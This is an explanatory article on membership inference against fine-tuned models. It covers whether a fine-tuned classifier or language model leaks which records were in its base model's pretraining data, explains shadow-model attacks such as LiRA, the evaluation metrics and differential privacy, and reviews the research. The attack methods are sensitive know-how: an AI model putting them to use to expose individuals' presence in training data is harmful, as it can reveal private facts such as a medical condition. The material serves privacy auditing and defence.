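# What a fine-tuned model reveals about the data its base model was trained on

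## What fine-tuning and membership inference are

Fine-tuning means taking a machine-learning model already trained on a large, general dataset and training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. The original model is called the base model, and the data it was trained on is the pretraining data. Training it further on the fine-tuning data produces the fine-tuned model. Small companies and individual researchers rarely have the data or computing power to train a large model from scratch, so they start with weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model responds to an input) that someone else produced. A fine-tuned model can therefore carry traces of data that whoever fine-tuned it never handled.

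Suppose a company trains an image model on a private collection of photographs from the web and never releases the model. A smaller firm uploads a few thousand labelled pictures of its own, receives a classifier fine-tuned from that model, and sells access to the classifier. Customers send in an image and get back a probability for each label. One customer has a photograph of a particular person and wants to know whether it was in the first company's collection, but cannot query the base model. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes an arrangement of this kind, with Google's Vertex AI as its example of the host, and warns that the fine-tuned model may leak information about the private pretraining data. Inherited leakage is whatever an outsider can learn about the pretraining data from the fine-tuned model.

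### From base model to fine-tuned model

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called a representation, from the previous layer's output, and the last layer turns the final representation into probabilities. During training, an algorithm computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, and updates the weights slightly to lower the loss. The right answer is the label for an image classifier and the next token, a word or part of a word, for a language model. Pretraining repeats these updates over the pretraining data. Fine-tuning continues training from the resulting weights on new data, and fine-tuning methods differ mainly in which weights they update.

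With frozen features, the developer replaces the base model's output layer with a new one that has random weights, and trains only that layer. All the other weights keep their pretrained values. A developer can also freeze just the first few layers and train the rest, in which case only the frozen layers are sure to keep their pretrained values. Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained values but can change every weight.

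Full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model for every task, which is expensive for large models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed adding small trained matrices to the fixed ones. Where the base model multiplies its input by a weight matrix W₀, the LoRA version multiplies by

W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, with r much smaller than d or k. Training changes A and B but not W₀. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a size found in GPT-3, and r = 4, the developer trains 98,304 numbers instead of about 151 million. The developer can then add BA to W₀ and release a single merged matrix. Anyone who has B and A can subtract BA from the merged matrix to recover W₀.

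Prefix tuning leaves the language model's weights unchanged. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trains a short series of vectors that the model treats like extra tokens placed before the user's text, though they don't correspond to real words. The vectors steer the output by supplying values at every layer that all later tokens can attend to.

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each kind of update for Pythia 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights.

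| Method | Base weights that stay unchanged | What training changes | Numbers trained (Pythia 1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | None for certain | Every weight | 1 billion |
| Output layer only | All except the output layer | The output layer | 100 million |
| Prefix tuning | All | Added prefix vectors | 130 million |
| LoRA | All, until the developer merges BA into them | Added matrices A and B | 1 million |

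The prefix figure looks high compared with Li and Liang's own experiments, where the number of trained parameters was about 0.1% of the number of weights in the model. This number depends on the implementation as well as the method, so a tester should ask for it rather than infer it from the method's name.

### Memorization, extraction and membership

A model has memorized a piece of training text when its weights store that text, and extraction occurs when the model outputs it. Researchers can't read stored text directly from the weights, so they define memorization through tests on the model's output, and these tests differ in what they count. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects the main definitions. A passage is discoverably memorized if the model, when given its beginning, continues with exactly the words that followed in the training data.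 It is extractable if someone without the training data could construct a prompt that makes the model produce it, which is closer to an outside attacker's position.

Whether a passage can be extracted also depends on how the model's tokens are chosen. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, and a passage that never appears this way may still appear when the model is sampled at random many times. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that the text is absent from the weights. To account for repeated sampling, one definition counts a passage as (n, p)-discoverable if it appears in at least one of n attempts with probability p or more.

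Counterfactual memorization compares models trained with the passage and models trained without it. This separates storage from good guessing, since a model may complete a common phrase correctly without ever having seen the particular document. Some testers also plant a canary, a made-up string, in the training data and check how highly the model ranks it in a set U of similar strings. Marek and colleagues score the result as

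exposure = log₂|U| − log₂(rank).

Among 1,024 candidates, the top-ranked string has an exposure of 10 and the bottom-ranked one an exposure of 0.

Membership inference only tries to determine, from a model's behaviour, whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. Even this can do harm. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* that someone who learns that a patient's clinical record was used to train a model for a disease can conclude that the patient has the disease. Extraction attacks also use membership inference to separate real training text from plausible text the model made up.

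Researchers usually set the test up as a game. A challenger trains a model on a dataset and tosses a coin. On heads, the challenger gives the attacker a record from that dataset, and on tails, a fresh record from the same source. The attacker queries the model and guesses whether the record was in the dataset. If the fresh record came from a different source, the attacker could win by noticing a difference in style or date, without learning anything about the model.

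In a direct attack on pretraining data, the attacker queries the base model. In an indirect attack, the attacker still tries to determine whether a record was in the pretraining data, but can query only the fine-tuned model. The membership inference game assumes a clean division between members and non-members. Overlap complicates this: if the same record is in both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data, the attacker can't tell from a positive result which stage of training produced the signal.

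### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio attack

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the simplest membership test classifies every record with a loss below a chosen threshold as a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable. Many of those images were easy to classify, such as a clear picture of a truck, and would get a low loss whether or not the model had trained on them.

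The remedy is to work out what a normal score would be for each record separately. Carlini and colleagues do this with shadow models, which are models that the tester trains to imitate the target, with known training data. Their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, runs as follows for one record:

1. Train many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
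2. Query each shadow model on the record, note the probability p that it gives to the correct label, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from the models that saw the record and another to the values from those that did not.
4. Query the target model, convert its answer in the same way, and divide the likelihood of that value under the first distribution by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio points to membership.

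Suppose the target gives a record a probability of 0.97, which converts to log-odds of about 3.5. Shadow models trained on the record average 4 and those not trained on it average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then about 19, which is good evidence of membership. If the record is easy, models that never saw it might already average 3.5, while those trained on it still average 4. The same 0.97 then gives a ratio slightly below 1, and the tester learns almost nothing.

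Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for most datasets. They included each record in the training data of half the models, so they could use the same set of models to test every record. An offline version is for testers who cannot train new models after learning which record is in question. It uses only models trained without the record, and the tester measures how unusual the target model's confidence would be for a non-member.

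Few testers can afford to pretrain even one shadow model for a large language model. A common substitute is a reference model. The tester subtracts the reference model's score on a text from the tested model's score to correct for how predictable the text is. This correction is less reliable if the reference model was also trained on the text, or was trained on much less writing of that kind, because the difference in scores then doesn't reflect membership alone.

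LiRA is still the usual benchmark, at least for testers who can train more than about 128 shadow models. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) found that LiRA is much weaker against carefully trained models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members, LiRA identified 10.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images under the original training recipe and 2.7% once the developer took stronger steps against overfitting. When the model was also fine-tuned from a base trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, LiRA identified only 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The experiment did not test whether anyone could detect the ImageNet photographs through the fine-tuned model, so it is not evidence that fine-tuning protects pretraining data.

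### What the scores mean

A membership test gives each record a score. The AUC ("area under the curve") is one of two common ways to summarize how well the scores work. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. If three members score 9, 4 and 3 and three non-members score 5, 2 and 1, the member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

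The AUC averages over everyone, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUC is barely above 0.5, even though those few people lose their privacy completely. They recommend instead reporting the true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed, low false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of members the test finds when it wrongly flags only a small share of non-members. At an FPR of 0.1% in their CIFAR-10 comparison, LiRA found 8.4% of members and the plain loss test found none, although their overall accuracies were close, at 63.8% and 59.4%. Measuring this reliably takes many non-members, because with only 1,000, an FPR of 0.1% is a single wrongly flagged record.

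How far to trust a positive result depends on something else again, namely how common members are among the candidates. Take a test with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, and 2,000 candidates of whom 1,000 are members. The test flags 50 members and one non-member, so about 98% of its flags are right. Then put the same 1,000 members in a pool of 1,000,000. The test still flags 50 members, but it also flags about 999 of the 999,000 non-members, and fewer than 5% of its flags are right. Jebreel and Sánchez give the general formula, in which π is the share of candidates who are members:

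precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Most published evaluations use the half-and-half pool, which is reasonable for comparing two attacks but overstates how sure an outsider with one photograph could be.

The actual FPR may also differ from the intended one, because an outsider has to set the threshold on shadow models without knowing whether it will work as well on the real model. When Jebreel and Sánchez set thresholds this way for their better-trained CIFAR-10 models, aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, the actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were.

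### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) approaches the problem from the side of the defence. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

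Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the record has little effect on which model comes out. The term δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, preferably less than one divided by the number of records.

The definition translates directly into a limit on membership tests, as *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) sets out in terms of false alarms and missed detections. In the vocabulary used here, one consequence is that

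TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.1%, no test can find more than about 0.27% of members, plus δ. With ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the right-hand side of the inequality exceeds 100% and sets no limit at that FPR. Training with ε = 8 may still reduce leakage in practice, but the guarantee does not establish this, so someone has to measure it.

The usual training method is DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient (the change to the weights computed from that record) to a maximum length and adds random noise before every update. Its guarantee covers the records used in that training run, which in DP fine-tuning are the fine-tuning data.

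### How the question arose

Researchers first applied membership tests to genomic data, and Shokri and colleagues applied them to machine-learning models in 2017. Early work dealt with models trained from scratch. In 2020 Zou and colleagues studied transfer learning, the general term for reusing a trained model on a new task, and distinguished three attacks. The first targets the base model's training data through the base model, the second targets the same data through the fine-tuned model, and the third targets the fine-tuning data through the fine-tuned model.

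Zou and colleagues trained a base model on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and fine-tuned all its layers on three other image sets. The direct attack reached an AUC of 0.906, and the attacks on the fine-tuning data reached 0.954 or more. The indirect attack scored between 0.495 and 0.528, no better than guessing, and they concluded that a fine-tuned model does not leak membership in its base model's data. The experiment could not support that conclusion, because they used a single shadow model by default, reported only average measures such as AUC and accuracy, and did not try the indirect attack on a model with frozen layers.

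In 2023, Abascal and colleagues wrote that no earlier work had studied membership inference on the pretraining data of a fine-tuned model. They cited Zou and colleagues only for attacks on fine-tuning data, overlooking the negative result from 2020. They did add a formal game for the indirect attack and a stronger method, Transfer Membership Inference, which detected members of the pretraining data through the fine-tuned model alone. By 2026, Marek and colleagues were listing the audit of pretraining data after fine-tuning as a separate stage of a full privacy assessment, though their own benchmark measures leakage of the fine-tuning data.

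## Deciding whose data is at risk and what the attacker can see

Before testing whether a fine-tuned model leaks data, the tester has to choose which data the attacker is after and what the attacker can see. The target may be the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data, and the attacker may see anything from a single predicted label to the full weights of two models. The same model can pass a test for one combination and fail a test for another.

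### Two bits and four audits

Marek and colleagues describe the membership of a single record, x, with two bits. Bit a is 1 if x is in the pretraining data, and bit b is 1 if x is in the fine-tuning data. In their game, a challenger sets each bit by tossing a coin, then trains a base model and fine-tunes it, including x at each stage only if that stage's bit is 1. The attacker receives x and one or both of the models, and guesses one or both bits.

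They define four audits, which differ in what the attacker receives and which bit values the attacker has to tell apart. Pairs in the table are (a, b).

| Audit | Models the attacker receives | What the attacker already knows | Null hypothesis | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base | Neither bit | a = 0 | a = 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Neither bit | b = 0 | b = 1 |
| Joint | Both | x is not in the pretraining data | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
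| Joint | Both | x is in the pretraining data | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Joint | Both | x is in both datasets or in neither | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Pretraining after fine-tuning | Both | x is not in the fine-tuning data | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

Suppose a woman describes her epilepsy medication on a public forum and later pastes the same text into a message to her clinic. A developer pretrains a language model on a web crawl that may include the forum. The clinic then fine-tunes the model on messages from some of its patients. The record x is her text.

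In the pretraining audit, the attacker queries the developer's model to find out whether the crawl included her post. A positive result means that the developer trained on her words, but doesn't connect her with the clinic. In the fine-tuning audit, the attacker has only the clinic's model and wants to know whether the clinic's data included her message. A positive result here would be worse for her because it would identify her as a patient. It is also harder to interpret, because the clinic's model might give her text a high probability only because the forum post was in the crawl.

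The joint audit helps with this by giving the attacker the base model and some background knowledge. If the forum went online after the crawl ended, a must be 0, and any sign of membership points to the clinic. If the developer has published the crawl and her post is in it, a is 1, and the attacker looks for what fine-tuning added. The remaining case applies when the attacker knows that the developer and the clinic both drew on the same archive. A positive result then shows that both trained on her text, but the test can't separate the effects of the two stages.

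The last audit assumes the clinic has confirmed that it left her message out, so b is 0. The attacker can use both the clinic's model and the developer's, and tries to determine whether the forum post was in the crawl. If the clinic ran only the fine-tuning audit and found nothing, it still wouldn't know how much risk people on the forum face.

### The same question without the base model

The last audit is the closest of the four to a test for inherited leakage, but its attacker has access to the base model. That setup suits an auditor who wants to know whether fine-tuning has made the pretraining data easier or harder to detect. An outsider with the base model would have little reason to attack the fine-tuned one.

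The game that Abascal and colleagues set up in 2023 takes the base model away:

1. The challenger receives a pretraining dataset sampled from one distribution, and a base model trained on it.
2. The challenger samples a fine-tuning dataset from another distribution and fine-tunes the base model on it.
3. As in the standard game, a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives a random record from the pretraining dataset or a new one from the same distribution.
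4. The attacker may query the fine-tuned model and draw samples from both distributions, but may not query the base model. The attacker then guesses whether the record was in the pretraining dataset.

In Marek and colleagues' notation, the attacker must guess *a* from the fine-tuned model alone. None of their four audits has exactly this setup. To measure inherited leakage, a tester can use the hypotheses from the audit of pretraining after fine-tuning, but give the attacker only the fine-tuned model.

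The games also differ in how they choose the record. Abascal and colleagues pick it at random, so their results describe a typical member of the pretraining data. Marek and colleagues start from a given x, so the tester can choose an unusual record that is more likely to stand out. Their last audit also rules out overlap by requiring b = 0. Abascal and colleagues' 2023 game has no such rule, though they examined overlap in a separate experiment. A tester who uses that game should check for shared records first.

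### What each kind of access allows

*SOFT* (2025), a paper on protecting fine-tuning data, notes that some attacks on pretraining data require access to the model's weights, others require its scores for each token, and others require only generated text.

Hiding the scores is not a complete defence. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites OSLO, a method that identifies members with high precision from predicted labels alone. The attacker uses substitute models to design small changes to an input, then checks how they affect the target's label.

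The indirect attack by Abascal and colleagues needs a confidence score for every label and shadow models that have been pretrained and then fine-tuned. To build the shadow models, the attacker must have samples from both the pretraining and fine-tuning distributions, and must know the architecture and training procedure. That is a lot for an outsider to have, although Abascal and colleagues point out that many other membership attacks assume the same. They didn't have the resources to pretrain language models, so for those experiments they fine-tuned copies of a public base model with known training and test data. They then trained a single classifier to judge all the texts.

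The base model is a natural reference model for an attacker who wants the fine-tuning data, and the model to attack for one who wants the pretraining data. For fine-tuning data, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs only token probabilities from the fine-tuned and base models, with no shadow models or samples from the training distribution. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses a classifier that the attacker can train without access to the fine-tuned model.

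An attacker with access to the weights can also compute losses, gradients and internal states. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) assumes an attacker who has the weights of both the fine-tuned model and the base model, but no information about the datasets or the fine-tuning settings. This realistically describes someone who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public site and reads on its page which base model it came from.

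| What the attacker has | What it allows | Data at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text only | Extraction and some membership tests | Either dataset |
| Predicted labels only | Tests of how the label responds to small changes in the input | Either dataset, in principle |
| Scores from the fine-tuned model, samples from both distributions, and the training recipe | Indirect attack with shadow models | Pretraining data |
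| Scores from both models | Comparison of the two models' scores | Fine-tuning data |
| Weights of both models | Tests that also use gradients and internal states | Fine-tuning data |
| Base model | Direct attack | Pretraining data |

A negative result applies only to the kind of access the tester simulated. If the simulated attacker saw only labels, an attacker who sees scores might still succeed.

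The tester also needs a list of true members and non-members to check the guesses against, which a real attacker can do without. Marek and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini out of their benchmark partly because the developers don't disclose the training data. They excluded some models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, for the same reason.

### When inherited leakage matters

If the base model's weights are public, an attacker can query it directly, and a model fine-tuned from it on unrelated data can't reveal anything more about the pretraining data. Inherited leakage therefore matters mainly when the attacker can't access the base model.

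The developer may never have released the base model. The strongest commercial models are available only through APIs, as *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) notes, so a customer who fine-tunes one never handles its weights. Other developers train on proprietary collections such as Google's JFT and don't release the resulting models. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) warns that this may still violate privacy "in a more implicit way". Selling access to models fine-tuned from an unreleased base model could violate privacy in this way.

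A developer may also withdraw a base model after learning what was in its training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that LAION-5B, a collection of 5 billion web images with captions, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. Deleting a base model trained on such a collection would not remove the models that other people had already fine-tuned from it.

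The developer may offer the base model only behind a filter that blocks passages copied from the training data, but whoever hosts a fine-tuned version may not run the same filter.

An attacker may be able to obtain a base model's weights even if the firm never released them directly. A firm that publishes the weights of a model fine-tuned with frozen features exposes all of the base model except its output layer, and one that releases LoRA's added matrices along with the merged weights exposes all of it. The tester should find out which weights are available before assuming that the attacker can reach the base model only through the fine-tuned one.

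### Whether web-scraped data is public

Much of the research on fine-tuning with differential privacy treats the pretraining data as public and protects only the fine-tuning data. If that assumption is right, it hardly matters whether a fine-tuned model leaks text from the web pages its base model was trained on.

*Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) informally defines a dataset as public if computing on it uses up none of the privacy budget, the total privacy loss the developer allows for the sensitive data. A dataset can meet this definition whatever it contains. In *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) describe two groups that pretrained on JFT as their public data and then fine-tuned privately on ImageNet, even though any researcher can download ImageNet and Google has never released JFT.

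The main argument for the convention is that private training works badly without it. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) cites results on turning table entries into sentences, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text. A privacy guarantee of ε = 8 lowered the score of a fine-tuned GPT-2 from 69.5 to 63.2, and that of a model without pretraining from 65.7 to 24.3.

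Ganesh and colleagues suggest that training must first find a good region of possible solutions and then refine one, and that the noise added for privacy does the most damage during the search. Pretraining completes the search without noise. They also construct tasks on which training on a little public data and then training privately succeeds, but using the same amount of either kind of data alone fails. Private training alone could succeed on their basic example with far more private data, so this result is about how much data private training needs.

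Arora and Ré (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Help Us Achieve Perfect Secrecy?*, propose sending a pretrained model to the user's device and giving it instructions and a few examples instead of fine-tuning it. Nothing leaves the device, so ε is 0 for the user's data. On six of seven benchmarks, the approach was competitive with training across many users' devices. This guarantee covers only the user's data. Arora and Ré describe the pretraining data as publicly available and treat models trained on sensitive data as out of scope.

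These arguments show that public pretraining is useful to the people in the fine-tuning data, but not that it is harmless to the people in the pretraining data. Ganesh and colleagues say they agree with all the concerns Tramèr and colleagues raise. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), an influential paper based on fine-tuning models pretrained on internet text, itself recommends building more carefully curated public corpora.

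Tramèr and colleagues argue that being accessible on the web does not make data public in the sense that matters. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as private. A user called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company is invented, but Peter W. is real and GPT-2 does produce his number, which he had once included in a report to the government. The company's privacy guarantee still holds, because it covers the users' messages and gives "absolutely no privacy" to the pretraining data. GPT-2's training data also included text that people never chose to publish, such as a transcript of several thousand chat messages whose writers probably didn't know they were being recorded.

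Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on personal information that is already online can cause further harm. They compare training to doxing, in which someone gathers scattered personal details and makes them easy to find. Doxing does harm even if every detail was already available somewhere. Their argument is moral and doesn't address legal liability.

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a web dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, and found credit card and passport numbers in it. They estimate that it includes at least 136,000 images of résumés and 100 million real faces that the automatic blurring missed. They acknowledge that personal data in a training set will not necessarily leak from the model.

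Mireshghallah and Li (2025) base a different objection on that gap. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, they call verbatim leakage of pretraining data an overrated threat. Developers train large language models on enormous, varied datasets and go through them only a few times. An attacker can usually extract an exact passage only if it appeared repeatedly in the data, and Mireshghallah and Li see no significant risk for text that appeared fewer than four times. They consider fine-tuning data more exposed because the datasets are smaller and training passes over them more often.

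However, Mireshghallah and Li don't defend the label "public". They write that people never consented to this use of their data, and they cite a scan of one web archive from December 2024 that found about 12,000 working passwords and access keys. About 63% of these appeared on more than one page, and repetition makes extraction easier. Their argument also depends on how developers train large language models. The image models in Abascal and colleagues' experiments went through their pretraining data 100 or 200 times, so the argument is little reassurance for models like those.

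## Why the base model's training data still affects the fine-tuned model

An indirect attack can work only if a pretraining record still affects the model after fine-tuning. It often does, because fine-tuning starts from weights that the record helped to set and doesn't undo all of the changes pretraining made.

### How one record changes the new scores

Suppose developers train two base models in the same way, except that only one of them trains on a particular photograph, x. Whenever the training algorithm reaches x, it adjusts that model's weights to lower the loss on x. Similar photographs would have caused much of that adjustment anyway. The rest is the trace that x leaves in the weights, and it tends to be larger if x is unusual.

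Because of this trace, the two models compute slightly different representations of x. Let h(x) be the representation that the output layer receives, and let Δh be its value in the model that trained on x minus its value in the other model. With frozen features, the new output layer has a row of weights w_k and a constant b_k for each new label k. It computes a score for each label,

s_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k,

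and a final step converts the scores into probabilities. If both models receive the same new output layer, their scores for x differ by

Δs_k = w_k · Δh.

This expression doesn't include the label that x had during pretraining. So even if the new task has no such label, the trace affects every new score whose weights don't cancel it.

Suppose representations have only three numbers and training on x changed its representation by Δh = (0.4, −0.1, 0). This change raises the score of a new label with weights (2, 1, 0) by 0.7, and that of a label with weights (1.5, 0, 1) by 0.6. It does not affect the score of a label with weights (0.2, 0.8, −3), so a tester who looked only at that label would not detect the change.

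Abascal and colleagues found this pattern in real image models. They pretrained classifiers on random halves of Tiny ImageNet, which has 110,000 small photographs in 200 classes, and fine-tuned them on the object photographs of Caltech101. Tiny ImageNet has a class for the dugong, a sea mammal related to the manatee, but Caltech101 does not. A fine-tuned model was more confident that a dugong photograph showed an elephant or a platypus if its pretraining data had included that photograph. Its confidence in "scissors" hardly changed. Presumably, training on the photograph strengthened features that the new output layer associates with certain animals, though the experiment doesn't identify those features.

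The effect is a difference between two groups of models, and it is less clear in a single fine-tuned model. Each output layer starts from random weights and adapts to its own base model's representations, so the "elephant" score for the same photograph varies between models for reasons unrelated to membership. A tester therefore needs shadow models here too.

### When fine-tuning changes the base weights too

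If the developer also updates the layers below the output, the representation of x changes again. Let θ be the base model's weights and δ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For a small δ,

h(x; θ + δ) ≈ h(x; θ) + J · δ,

where J is the matrix of derivatives, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each number in the representation. Now apply this to the two base models. Fine-tuning changes the weights of the model that trained on x by δ₁ and those of the other model by δ₀. If J is about the same for both, their representations of x now differ by roughly

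Δh + J · (δ₁ − δ₀).

If fine-tuning changes both models in the same way, the second term is zero and the trace keeps its full size. While the approximation holds, the trace shrinks only if the second term points against Δh, which means fine-tuning is bringing the two models closer together. If δ is too large for the approximation to hold, the trace can also vanish.

How far fine-tuning brings the models together depends on how tightly the new data constrain the weights. For a single weight whose loss is a parabola with curvature λ, each training step of size η multiplies the gap between two starting values by 1 − ηλ. With ηλ = 0.01, about 37% of the gap remains after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 1,000. With λ = 0, the gap doesn't shrink. A large network has far more weights than a small fine-tuning dataset can determine, so the loss is almost flat along many combinations of weights,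 and traces of the base model's training data can persist there through a long fine-tuning run.

Fine-tuning can also make a trace harder to detect without shrinking it. The order of the examples varies between runs, and when a tester trains shadow models, the choice of examples varies too. Larger changes to the weights usually bring more of this random variation, which the tester must separate from the effect of x. This fits the image experiments by Abascal and colleagues, in which the attack still worked but grew weaker as they updated more layers.

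Partial updates combine the two cases. If the developer freezes only the first few layers, the trace in those layers stays intact, but the later layers may amplify or dampen it. With LoRA, the trace in W₀ also stays intact, and the added matrices can only offset or obscure it in the output.

A model fine-tuned on unrelated data can't leak more about the base model's training data than the base model itself does, because anyone who has the base model could do the same fine-tuning and run any attack on the result.

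### How close the weights stay to the base model's

Several recent methods test whether one model descends from another, usually so a developer can prove that someone has reused their model. These methods also give an idea of how much of the base model remains after fine-tuning.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare the weights of two models without running either of them. Their method applies to networks made of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. For each block, they multiply the matrices that compute the correction to get a single square matrix M with d rows, and split it into two parts:

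M = (tr(M)/d) · I + E.

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and I is the identity matrix. Independently trained networks tend to share the first part, so it isn't evidence of ancestry, and Thakur and Khoury discard it. The second part, E, is specific to the model. Their lineage score is the cosine similarity between the two models' E matrices, averaged over the blocks. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Shuffling the neurons inside a block doesn't change M, so it can't disguise a copied model.

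The researchers tested the score on small language models with about 30 million weights, which they had trained for three epochs (passes through the data) on a collection of short stories. They also compared Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with three models derived from it and seven models of the same architecture that other developers had trained independently.

| Model compared with the original | Lineage score |
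|---|---|
| Small model, after LoRA training and merging | 0.998 |
| Small model, fine-tuned for one epoch | 0.980 |
| Small model, trained independently | 0.003 |
| Small student, distilled from the original's answers | 0.002 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.995 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.996 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.336 |
| Seven independent models with Llama-2-7B's architecture | 0.0004 or less |

The small models were fine-tuned on data from the same story collection used in their pretraining, so their high scores are not surprising. The chat models are better evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves most of the structure in place. CodeLlama went through much more extensive further training and scored lower, which shows that fine-tuned models can differ widely in how much they have changed.

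None of these scores shows whether a particular record left a trace. Two matrices with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ by √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2 when each is scaled to length 1. One passage among millions would normally account for a far smaller part of the weights, so fine-tuning could erase its trace and leave the score at 0.98. A model with a score of 0.336 might still reproduce a passage that its base model had memorized strongly.

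Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, test whether one model descends from another in a way that accounts for what fine-tuning removes. They build a third model by subtracting the suspected descendant's weights from the parent's and adding the difference to the parent's initial weights. They then run all three models on a set of probe inputs and convert the responses to vectors. If the descent is real, the parent's vector should roughly equal the sum of the descendant's, which represents what it inherited, and the third model's, which represents what fine-tuning altered or discarded. This can hold however the parent's knowledge is divided between the two, so a positive result doesn't show what happened to any one training record.

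*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses the order of the training data to test whether one model descends from another. Language models tend to give slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in training than to texts from early on. A developer who shuffled the training data and recorded the order can query a suspected descendant on those texts and check whether its probabilities correlate with their positions. Because the order was random, any correlation in an independently trained model is due to chance.

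They ran this test on more than 40 models, each with 1 to 12 billion weights, that various people had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. In all but six cases the p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower. Fine-tuning had therefore preserved some effect of when the base model was trained on each text, which is much more specific than a general resemblance between weights.

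This still falls well short of membership inference on one text, because the probabilities of individual texts are noisy and the trend becomes clear only over a great many of them. For example, a rank correlation of 0.02 across 100,000 texts would have a p-value below one in a billion, although position in training would explain only 0.04% of the variation in ranks. The test also compares only texts that the base model trained on, early ones with late ones, so it doesn't have to distinguish either from text that the model never trained on.

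### What a student learns from a teacher's answers

Distillation trains a new model, called the student, to imitate the answers of an existing model, called the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make small models that perform nearly as well as large ones. Some researchers have also proposed it as a privacy measure, because the student can learn from the teacher without training on the teacher's data.

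Traces of training data could pass from one model to another through its weights or through its answers, and distillation helps to separate the two. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, but in Thakur and Khoury's test, the distilled students' weights were no more similar to their teachers' than those of unrelated models were. If such a student reveals something about data that only the teacher trained on, the information must have come through the teacher's answers.

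Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They removed 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10 and divided the remaining photographs into 30,000 for teachers and 14,725 for students. A teacher trained on its own photographs and then produced probabilities for the student photographs, and the student trained on those probabilities. To attack the student, they adapted LiRA by training shadow teachers with and without each record and distilling a shadow student from each teacher. They used the shadow students to work out what scores a student gives to records its teacher trained on.

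On average, the attack was less accurate on students than on teachers, but some records gained very little protection. For 5% of the teacher's records, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on a set of shopping records, and less than 4 on a set of hospital records.

A teacher's answers about some photographs can reveal a different photograph, x, that was used in training, because training on x changes the weights, which determine the representation of every input. The teacher's score for another photograph, x′, therefore changes by w_k · Δh(x′), where Δh(x′) is the effect of x on the representation of x′. This change is usually tiny, but it may be larger for a few photographs.

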